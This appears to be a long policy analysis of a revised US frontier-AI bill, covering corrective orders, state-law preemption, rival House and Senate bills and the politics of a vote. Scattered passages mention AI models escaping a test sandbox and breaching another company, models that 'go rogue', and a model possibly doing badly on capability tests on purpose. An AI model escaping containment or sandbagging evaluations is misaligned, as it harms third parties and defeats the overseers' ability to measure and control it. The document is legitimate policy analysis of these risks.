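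The difference would be greatest if Tamarack planned to publish the model's weights. After publication, anyone could run a copy without the monitoring, and no order to Tamarack could get the copies back. If Tamarack is already training a successor on this model's answers, an order that covers only the first model may also leave the same weakness in the next one. Under the July bill, emergency orders also applied to such successors.

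Tamarack appeals the order in court. Even if the final text contains nothing on appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, would normally let the company challenge a final order. A judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or went beyond what the law allows. Congress would still have to settle questions such as which court would hear the case, how fast, and whether Tamarack must start work while it waits. Tamarack would lose money if it built a monitoring system and then won, but waiting would leave the public exposed to the risk throughout a lawsuit the company might lose.

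Suppose the judge upholds the order and Tamarack still does nothing. The government then asks for penalties and a court order requiring Tamarack to comply. At $1 million a day, the July bill's maximum for breaking its reporting rules, 100 days of refusal would cost $100 million, or 1.25% of Tamarack's annual revenue. Its managers might accept that cost, but they would be much less willing to defy the court order.

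### Correction or shutdown

The best argument for corrective orders is that officials would use them sooner than suspensions. Suspending a popular model cuts off everyone who relies on it, including hospitals and other businesses. A Commerce Secretary would hesitate to do that over a fault in one safeguard, and the company would fight it hard. An order to repair the safeguard is far less disruptive, so officials can issue it earlier and on weaker evidence. Fathom, the group behind the independent verification approach, asked for such tools in July.

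The July bill's emergency power probably did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but the revision might. Officials would need to show a foreseeable and material risk that a model would escape and do very large harm. Showing this seems possible after a model had already escaped and attacked another company. Officials could then order a stronger sandbox before the next test without restricting OpenAI's products.

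When a model ought to be offline, an official under pressure from the company may also prefer the milder power, and order a repair in the hope that it works. The power to order repairs should therefore be linked to the power to suspend. For example, an order could state that the office will consider a suspension if the repair has not worked by a certain date.

Lack of federal expertise is the more immediate worry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent, and points to the recent departures of Chris Fall and of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Its author did not expect CAISI to work particularly well in the near future, but would be surprised if a new office in the same department did better. The paper was discussing the July bill, under which officials mainly licensed auditors and read their reports.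 Officials need more expertise to order engineering changes. A bad order could, for instance, make a company replace a safeguard that worked with one that only looked better on paper.

The evaluators would supply much of the missing knowledge. Officials would usually choose between an evaluator's recommendation and a company's alternative, which is easier than designing a correction themselves. The July bill also provided for panels of outside experts on particular catastrophic risks, though only to advise on IVO licenses. Trahan could let the same panels advise on corrective orders. The government would still need a few people of its own who can tell when an evaluator is wrong.

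The delay is partly due to fairness, since the company needs a chance to reply, someone has to test its reply, and a court may have to hear the case. In the Tamarack example, officials had the findings at once but waited 30 days for the evaluator's opinion on the company's response, which used up more than half of the time before release. The July bill had a faster procedure for cases where an IVO learned something that overturned its earlier conclusions. The IVO had seven days to report it, and the company's response had to reach the government within 21 days after that. A similar procedure would suit weaknesses that evaluators find shortly before a release. Requiring companies to give evaluators a minimum period with each new model would help even more.

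Political misuse is harder to guard against, because an abusive order might look much like a legitimate one. The definition of catastrophic risk would rule out the crudest abuses, such as an order to change a model's answers about an election, but officials could still enforce the rules selectively. If two companies had the same weakness, only the one that had criticized the president might receive an order. The president could still dismiss a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary at will.

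The July bill contained some useful protections against misuse of emergency orders. It required the Commerce Secretary to put the facts and reasons for a final order in writing, apply any testing methods the department had published, and send each order to Congress within three days. Final orders would be public, apart from sensitive details. A company could ask the Secretary to lift an order and get an answer within 14 days. If corrective orders came with the same requirements, a company that suspected unfair treatment could compare its order with those its competitors had received. An exact account of how a safeguard fails would also show people how to get around it, so officials could publish such details after the company had made the repair.

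These protections apply only when officials issue an order. A friendly administration could also favor a company by ignoring an evaluator's warnings, leaving no order to examine. The final text could require officials to respond to every serious finding within a fixed time, and to give Congress their reasons whenever they decide not to act.

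## 19 November 2026: how stronger state laws would survive

Trahan's revision would give federal officials more power over developers but leave states more power than either earlier version. Federal requirements would override weaker state standards, while stronger state standards would stay in force. A developer that met every federal requirement could therefore still have to meet further requirements in a stricter state. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and the July clause would have barred states from regulating three subjects, with no end date.

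The change matters most for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the main targets of the July clause.

### The three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53. An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms, extensive testing and incident reports within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 dropped the shutdown and testing requirements and gave companies 15 days to report an incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

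*California SB 53* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as the July bill, 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The July bill closely resembles SB 53 and shares whole phrases with it, so its drafters must have worked from the California law.

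The July bill drops an important condition from California's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it was not a loss of control under California's definition.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law will require yearly audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

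The table compares the three laws with the July bill, because the final federal text may keep many of that bill's numbers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | July federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 | Not law |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
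| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus continuing assessment of the very largest |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

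No single law is the strictest on everything. Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The July bill has the heaviest fines, because each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went 30 days without a framework could owe $30 million under that bill, while in California it might owe $1 million.

### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual revenue discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, and both California and New York law cover the incident. Suppose also that Congress has passed the revision with a federal deadline of seven days, a figure invented here to fall between the two state deadlines. All the deadlines run from discovery.

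- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** the report to New York is due. The 72-hour deadline is stricter than the federal one, so it survives.
- **Monday 8 March, 9 a.m.:** the federal report is due.
- **Tuesday 16 March:** the report to California would have been due. Federal law displaces this deadline because it is weaker.

The company gets no extra time, because New York still requires a report by Thursday. Under a federal ceiling, the company could have waited until the following Monday, and New York might not have heard about the incident at all.

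The company's reporting duty to California is less clear. If federal law displaces only the 15-day deadline, California could still require a report, due by 8 March. If it displaces the whole duty, California gets no report unless federal officials pass theirs on. Trahan's text should settle this, because a state can hardly act on an incident it doesn't know about.

If lives are at risk, California's deadline is only 24 hours, which would be 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March. Unless the federal law had an equally short deadline for emergencies, this part of SB 53 would survive even though the ordinary 15-day deadline would not.

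If Trahan keeps the July bill's 72 hours, the federal deadline will be the same as New York's. A developer could then argue that New York's rule does not survive because it is not stronger than the federal one. The simplest solution is to displace state rules only if they are less strict than the federal ones, so that equally strict state rules survive.

### Laws that are stronger in one way and weaker in another

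Audits are harder to rank than deadlines because the stronger check can depend on a company's size. For a company that earns $8 billion a year, the revision's embedded evaluators are probably a stronger check than Illinois's yearly audit. If the $5 billion threshold that Faisal reported is right, a company that earns $2 billion may have no federal evaluator, and Illinois's audit would then be the stronger check.

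In June the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan cited the Clean Air Act as a model of federal and state governments working together. That law deals with mixed cases in two ways. For factories and power plants, a state may not enforce an emission limit that is less stringent than the federal one, so each limit is compared separately. For new cars, Congress generally bars states from setting their own emission standards, but California can get a waiver if its standards are at least as protective "in the aggregate". Congress added that phrase in 1977 because California wanted a looser limit on carbon monoxide in exchange for a tighter one on nitrogen oxides.

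Comparing AI laws rule by rule would leave a developer with the strictest deadline from one state, the strictest audit from another and the federal rules on everything else, a combination no legislature would have voted for. Comparing whole laws would keep each state's package intact, but someone would have to decide whether a yearly audit makes up for a later deadline. The SAFE AI Act, a rival plan with a similar rule, raises the same problem.

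A weak state rule does little harm, because companies must meet the federal minimum anyway. Keeping California's 15-day deadline, for example, would at worst mean an extra report. But wrongly striking down a strong state rule would remove a protection, which is a good reason to resolve doubtful cases in the state's favor.

Someone still has to decide whether a state's law is strong enough to survive. The Commerce Department would know the subject best, but its view might change with each president. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, withdrew California's waiver for greenhouse gas rules on cars in 2019, under Trump, and restored it in 2022, under Biden. The present administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so few states would trust it to judge theirs. Judges are more independent but slower. If they decide, the text should keep a state law in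 force until a court rules against it.

The section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them also violates California law. This would spare companies a second report without federal preemption, but the federal law would not have to require developers to send their reports to California.

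### Before the federal rules are ready

Under the July clause, state laws could have lapsed long before the federal audits began. A floor reduces this problem but may not remove it.

If the revision becomes law on 1 July 2027 and keeps the July bill's timetable, the Commerce Department would have until 28 December to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and companies would have until 1 July 2028 to publish theirs. If state laws are compared with what federal law will eventually require, California's framework rule might count as weaker and lapse on the first day. Neither government would then require a framework for the next year. If state laws are compared with federal duties already in effect, California's rule would stay until the federal one replaced it.

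The second reading makes more sense, and it would give the auditing institute AVERI the delay it asked for in July, but the text should state it explicitly. The timing could matter a good deal in Illinois, where audits start in 2028. If the federal evaluators are not ready by then, Illinois's audits might be the only ones any American law requires.

The same wording would help if a court struck down part of the federal law, the danger that *Congress moves at tech pace* identified in the July bill. With no federal rule left on that point, no state rule would count as weaker, so states could enforce theirs again.

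### The case for a floor

Supporters of a floor want states to keep experimenting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" that have tried different approaches to AI. For example, they have set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Fisher Phillips called SB 1047's 72-hour deadline "aggressive", and California settled for 15 days. New York and Illinois then chose 72 hours anyway. The July bill also set 72 hours, a rule Congress could copy from those two states.

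CSIS draws a different lesson from the same history. The most demanding state proposals failed, and the ones that passed were modest and close to what companies already did. It suggests that Congress could use the laws that passed as a blueprint for a federal law that preempts state laws. This works for published frameworks, on which the states largely agree, but less well for audits. Illinois has not yet run one, so a federal ceiling passed in 2027 would end the experiment before anyone had seen the results.

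States may also want to strengthen their laws later. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The July clause would have stopped California from requiring safety frameworks or audits of those companies, whereas a federal floor would allow the state to require them.

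The other main argument is that federal officials may not enforce their own rules. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson of ARI, in opposing the June draft, presented the states as a backstop for an inactive Congress. States would be just as useful as a backstop for an inactive agency. Under a federal floor, state attorneys general could sue under their own state's law without asking for federal reports. They also would not have to wait for a federal case to end, as they would under the July bill.

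California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 gives no state official the power to order a specific repair. If federal officials refused to issue a corrective order, California could issue one only if its legislature passed a new law, which the federal floor would allow.

Some critics overstated what states would have lost under the earlier versions. The June draft preserved general civil rights laws and would have introduced national audits, but Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

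### The case for one rule

President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congressman Jay Obernolte's office made a similar case for the July bill, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised that bill's "coherent federal standard".

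Part of their case is the cost of complying with many state laws. If each extra law cost a developer $2 million a year in lawyers, staff and filings (a made-up but plausible figure), ten would cost $20 million. That is 4% of revenue for a smaller company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% for a large laboratory that earns $50 billion. Much of the expense would come from repeating the same work in different formats, so a shared form that every state accepted would remove a lot of it and leave the stricter rules in place.

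Conflicting duties are harder to fix. Suppose one state required developers to keep users' conversations for a year so that investigators could study incidents, and another required them to delete the conversations after 30 days. A company might have to run its service differently in the two states. A federal ceiling that covered the subject would resolve the conflict, but a federal minimum would not. The three existing laws are too similar for this to be a serious problem today, but it could become one. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

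If a company could not obey both a federal order and a state law, the federal order would override the state law, even if the Act set only a minimum standard that states could exceed. This would happen if a corrective order told a company to keep a dangerous flaw secret until it was repaired, while a state law required immediate publication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving some state claims did not stop federal law from overriding state law that conflicted with it.

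Supporters of uniformity also worry about competition with China. This concern is strongest for rules that delay new models. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report by the time it releases a model, but not to wait for the state's approval. A federal floor would allow a future state law to require approval, and one large state might then delay a release nationwide. This is a fair objection to setting no upper limit on state laws.

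Some positions fall in between. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) objected to the June draft's "sweeping preemption" but wanted to fix the draft rather than abandon it. Congress could, for example, set one format for incident reports but let states choose shorter deadlines. Companies would still get some of the savings of a single standard.

### What the courts would still have to decide

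Companies and the Justice Department can already challenge state AI laws. A floor would weaken some of their arguments but not others.

The revised Act would help states most against claims that federal law already displaces theirs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president. A federal agency, however, can override state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject.

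Trump's order of December 2025 told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a national AI reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission would have to base such a standard on existing statutes, which deal mainly with communications networks. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI that expressly kept stronger state rules, the commission would find it much harder to argue that an older, more general law let it preempt them. Trahan could remove most of the remaining doubt by specifying that no other federal law preempts them either.

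Jung, of TechFreedom, a think tank skeptical of heavy technology regulation, argues that preempting state AI laws will take bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. EPIC and TechFreedom want different things from AI policy, but both views suggest that the administration cannot settle the question of preemption alone.

A floor would protect state laws less against the claim that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, though that claim is not especially strong. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Congress can also permit a state to burden interstate commerce, but it must do so very clearly. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Court found that a clause preserving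 state authority over electricity did not give that permission. A sentence in Trahan's bill that only preserves stronger state laws might not be enough either. She would need to add that Congress consents to their effects on interstate commerce.

Congress cannot give states permission to violate free speech or equal protection, so a company could still argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework is compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Safety frameworks are more technical and less politically charged, so California has a better case for SB 53, but the outcome is uncertain. A ruling against the state could also endanger the federal framework requirement, because the First Amendment limits Congress too, so state laws would be a poor backstop against this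 challenge.

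## After 19 November 2026: reception, rival plans and the route to a vote

### First reactions

The day after the release, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revised FRONTIER Act "might have a shot" even if Congress has only a few months to act. The article appeared in *Transformer*, an AI policy newsletter whose writers favor strong safety rules. It cited the growing number of members of Congress who want to ban recursive self-improvement, and noted that Congress can move fast when it wants to. But it called the prospects for any federal law on that schedule grim and considered the states a better bet.

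The same article reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, which could widen the use of corrective orders. A laboratory that let its models design and train their own successors might have fallen outside the July definition as long as the models stayed obedient. Under the revision, officials could ask whether the laboratory had adequately reduced the risk from the automation itself, and could perhaps order it to have a person approve each large training run.

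The text will need to define where ordinary help from AI ends. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research now drives most of the speed-up. A definition that covered any such contribution would apply to every large laboratory today, but one that required full automation might apply too late to be useful.

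By 4 December, *Transformer* was comparing Trahan's plan with two newer bills. Hashim and colleagues called it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. The July bill required officials to write minimum requirements for a developer's framework, which is a plan, but set no level of safety that the model itself had to reach. Corrective orders would partly fill that gap, one company at a time. This approach suits a field where nobody yet agrees on good standards, but a company can't know in advance what officials will accept.

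The comments that safety groups, think tanks and trade associations made in July were about the earlier text, so they are not verdicts on the revised bill. For example, ARI objected to the preemption clause, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in force.

### What the White House is doing instead

The administration has been building its own system without waiting for Congress. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting the group commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By early December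 it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The president, who called the warnings about AI a hoax, is now putting forward two of the main elements of Trahan's bill, outside auditors and incident reports. The White House is also moving much faster than the July bill would have, since the first licensed audits under that bill might have taken two and a half years.

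This could hurt or help Trahan. Republicans can argue that a law is unnecessary if companies are already hiring auditors. But a company that has hired auditors has less to lose from a law requiring them, and might prefer published rules to instructions that the White House can change at any time. A statute would also bind the next administration, which could otherwise drop the program on its first day.

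### The SAFE AI Act

Trahan's was one of two House plans released on 19 November. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the other, an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent, under federal oversight and with "due process" for the companies, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

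Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy liked that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", and said companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported.

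The draft goes further than the announcement suggested. The table compares it with Trahan's plan, using Hashim and colleagues' account of the draft.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy |
| Published in November | Section-by-section summary | Outline, with draft text on 2 December |
| Who tests the models | Independent evaluators, whom the government assigns | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
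| Safety standards for models | None that bind | Set by the government |
| Frameworks and incident reports | Yes; reports include near misses | Yes |
| Power over a model with weak safeguards | Corrective order | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Emergency power | Officials can pause a model | Officials can halt a model almost as soon as the law passes |
| Recursive self-improvement | A new category of catastrophic risk | Officials can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |
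| Penalties | Civil penalties and court orders | Civil penalties |
| Harm to third parties | No new liability in the summary | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Government evaluators would not work for the companies they test, which removes the conflict of interest that made the July bill's auditors hard to trust. But the government would have to hire them, and those companies can pay a good engineer far more than a federal salary. Trahan's plan needs fewer federal experts because private evaluators would do most of the technical work.

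The two plans also differ on when testing must happen. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model both before the company uses it internally and before it goes to customers. This would settle whether officials could order a repair to a model that only the company's own researchers use, which Trahan's summary leaves open.

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, could require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. It could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim thinks these powers are enough to ban fully automated AI research, and calls this the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

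Trahan's plan covers the same risk, but before acting, officials would have to find that a particular developer had not adequately reduced it. Under the SAFE AI Act, they could set limits in advance. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. If CAISI allowed a laboratory to use at most 30% of its computing power for experiments that AI agents design and run, inspectors could check the usage records. A limit on capabilities depends on tests, and a company near its limit would have a reason to let its model do badly on them.

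**Liability.** The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had not intended, shows how the liability rule might work. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would generally have to show that OpenAI had been careless. Under the SAFE AI Act, it might only have to show that OpenAI's models did the damage, depending on how the draft defines an unintended action. The rule would give companies a financial reason to contain their models even if no official inspected them. It would do less about the worst catastrophes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

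Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, a delay Hashim considers the bill's biggest problem. If it were enacted on 1 July 2027, the standards would start to apply on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. Until then, the Commerce Secretary would have the emergency power but few of the routine ones. The delay looks less unusual beside the July FRONTIER Act, whose audits could have taken longer to start. Unless Trahan shortened that timetable in her revision, her plan has the same problem.

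### A licensing bill in the Senate

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third plan in the Senate in early December. His MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the July FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the way the Trump administration already handles new models.

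The three bills would deal differently with Tamarack, the invented company whose model still gave useful help with a biological weapon in 5 of 200 attempts after the company installed a stricter filter.

- **Revised FRONTIER Act:** Officials decide whether Tamarack has adequately reduced the risk. If they think it hasn't, they can order it to monitor users across conversations. Until they decide, Tamarack can go ahead with the release.
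- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators test the model before Tamarack's own researchers start using it. If the federal standard allows useful help in only 1 of 200 attempts (an invented figure), the model fails, and the Commerce Secretary can block its release.
- **MONITOR Act:** Tamarack applies for approval. If officials do nothing, the model stays unreleased.

A slow or understaffed office would therefore endanger the public under Trahan's plan, while under Schiff's it would mainly cost the company money. Licensing also makes it easier to punish a company that has annoyed the president, because officials could leave its application unanswered and the company would have no written order to challenge in court. A deadline for decisions would help, but Congress would have to choose what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would again let a slow office endanger the public,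 while automatic refusal would still let officials punish a company by ignoring its application.

All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, senators were still negotiating a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trahan was therefore not alone in dropping preemption, and if she tried to restore it to win Republican votes, Democrats could turn to the other two bills.

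### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for federal power over dangerous models in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

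Amodei was outlining his own law, so his proposal is not an endorsement of Trahan's. Both cover outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies. Amodei's would go further on training by including a power to block a training run before the model exists. Trahan's summary does not make clear whether a corrective order could stop training at all.

The proposal was also a big change for Anthropic. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Lawmakers who have seen both the draft and the new proposal may want to know which one Anthropic's lobbyists will support when a committee votes on amendments.

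David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation, often to keep competitors out. In his reply to Amodei, Sacks did not directly address Trahan's bill.

Sacks's objection has some force against rules that a small company could not afford to follow. It is weaker against Amodei's waiting period, which would slow down whichever laboratory had the strongest model, often Anthropic. It is also fairly weak against Trahan's outside evaluations if Faisal is right that they would apply only above $5 billion in annual revenue, because new competitors would be exempt until they grew that large. But if the White House distrusts a plan because a leading AI company wants it, public support from the industry may help Trahan less than she would hope.

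Other industry leaders have made more general appeals. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. Brockman had earlier been a main donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation. By mid-October the fund had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and groups that favor safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. The industry's opponents in Congress therefore have less reason to fear its spending than they did a year ago.

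### Who should write the law

Several committees in each chamber can claim jurisdiction over AI bills, and their leaders compete for credit and control. Faisal, drawing on a *New York Times* report, calls these disputes a main reason why no bill has got far. The July FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. A broader bill could also go to others, such as Judiciary for its liability rules or Homeland Security for its incident reports. Each committee can delay the bill or ask for changes.

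In the Senate, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants to get around the problem with a new committee. In September he filed a resolution to create a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with power to subpoena AI executives and obtain their communications and financial records. The Senate can create such a committee without the House or the president, so this is one of the few proposals that Democrats could carry out soon after taking control in January. Gallego would have to refile the resolution in the new Congress.

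A select committee would be good at investigating, since it could, for instance, make a company hand over internal messages about a model that escaped its test environment. It could write the law only if the Senate gave it that power. Many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations. If this one were the same, an AI bill would still have to pass through a standing committee such as Commerce.

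Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, favors a joint committee with members from both chambers, which could keep the House and Senate from spending months on incompatible bills. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and existing joint committees generally can't send bills to the floor. Van Hollen complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks, but a new committee would also need time to hire staff and learn the subject.

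Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, have raised objections, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. There is a reasonable case for leaving the work with the Commerce Committee, which already has staff who know the field and oversees the department that would issue the corrective orders. Adding a committee without taking authority from the old ones could give the bill another place to stall.

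On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader and urged them to put AI safety on the agenda from their first day. Hashim and colleagues cite the letter as an example of the calls in Congress to ban recursive self-improvement. A majority leader can't end the committees' rivalries but can give their chairs a deadline to settle them, and can decide which bill gets time on the floor. The timing of the letter was sensible, because candidates are most likely to make promises while they still need votes.

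### The last weeks of the old Congress

The FRONTIER Act has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in September that it would no longer advance, according to Faisal.

Hashim and Irwin reported that in October some Democrats still feared Republicans would use the session after the election to push through a bill of their choosing. These Democrats thought it might be the bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate, or the July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its preemption clause. Guthrie said that month that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", so he may be more interested in a narrow shutdown bill than in a new regulator.

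Faisal expects further talks and narrower bills in the near term. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, want to add tighter limits on chip exports to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. A short provision on a subject that both parties have discussed for years can pass that way. Trahan's plan, with its new office, evaluators and treatment of state laws, would be much harder to attach, especially before lawmakers have studied the full text.

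### January and the House

Trahan will have to start over in the new Congress. The Energy and Commerce Committee will probably handle her bill, and Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is the presumptive chair. Trahan sits on the committee and will be in its majority. None of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors sits on it, so she will have an advantage when Pallone decides which text to start from. He could also combine the two bills, perhaps by adding the SAFE AI Act's standards to Trahan's evaluators and corrective orders. Faisal writes that the incoming Democratic chairs already back stronger oversight, including reports of incidents to Congress within 48 hours. That would be a day sooner than the July bill's deadline for reports to the Commerce Department.

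The bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, is looking for common ground among the proposals. The caucus is informal, so it can't mark up a bill or send one to the floor. It could still help Trahan find Republican cosponsors, and the Senate would see a bill with several of them very differently.

She may have more trouble with her own party than the election result suggests. Irwin and colleagues expected Democrats to split into several groups on AI, and one party insider told them, "There is no plan." Some Democrats want to start with widely accepted rules, such as making California's and New York's disclosure requirements national. Others want independent audits and limits on chip exports. Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders favor moratoriums and protections for workers, and many new members have no settled view.

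Trahan's bill falls roughly in the middle of this range, which should help it in a full House vote. But each group may hold out for its own changes. A progressive might ask for a ban on new data centers and a moderate for a lighter audit, and a bill that tried to satisfy both would probably lose the few Republicans who might vote for it.

### The Senate and the president

Getting 60 votes in the Senate will require Republican support, and so far only one Republican, Maloy, has put her name to any of the three plans. Maloy presents state authority as a benefit for Utah, which is encouraging for Trahan. The Texas conservative Chip Roy rejected federal preemption in June for a similar reason. A federal floor may therefore attract some conservatives who dislike Washington overruling their states, but put off others who want a single rule for business.

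Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill switch bill, argued in an op-ed summarized by Hashim and colleagues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. A corrective order fits that description better than a license does, because it does not affect other companies' models and usually keeps the faulty one in use during the repair.

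Obernolte could make the most difference. He and Trahan are still talking, and a senator who distrusts a Democratic bill might listen to a Republican who helped write the first version. But he spent the summer promising developers one clear set of rules. To back the revision as it stands, he would have to accept that California and New York can add their own rules.

President Trump would probably veto the bill as written. He has resisted broad federal regulation as a threat to American competitiveness, and he wants one national standard, which the revision would no longer provide. An override would need 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. His administration's demand for outside auditors suggests that he objects less to oversight than to having Congress prescribe it. A bill that mostly put the White House's own program into law might therefore have a chance, but many Democrats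 would question giving this administration more power over companies it has already quarreled with.

California may change the bargaining before Congress votes. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement and issue emergency shutdown orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said the next day that he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Under Trahan's plan, a resulting state law could go further than the federal one and remain in force, unless it made a company disobey a federal order.

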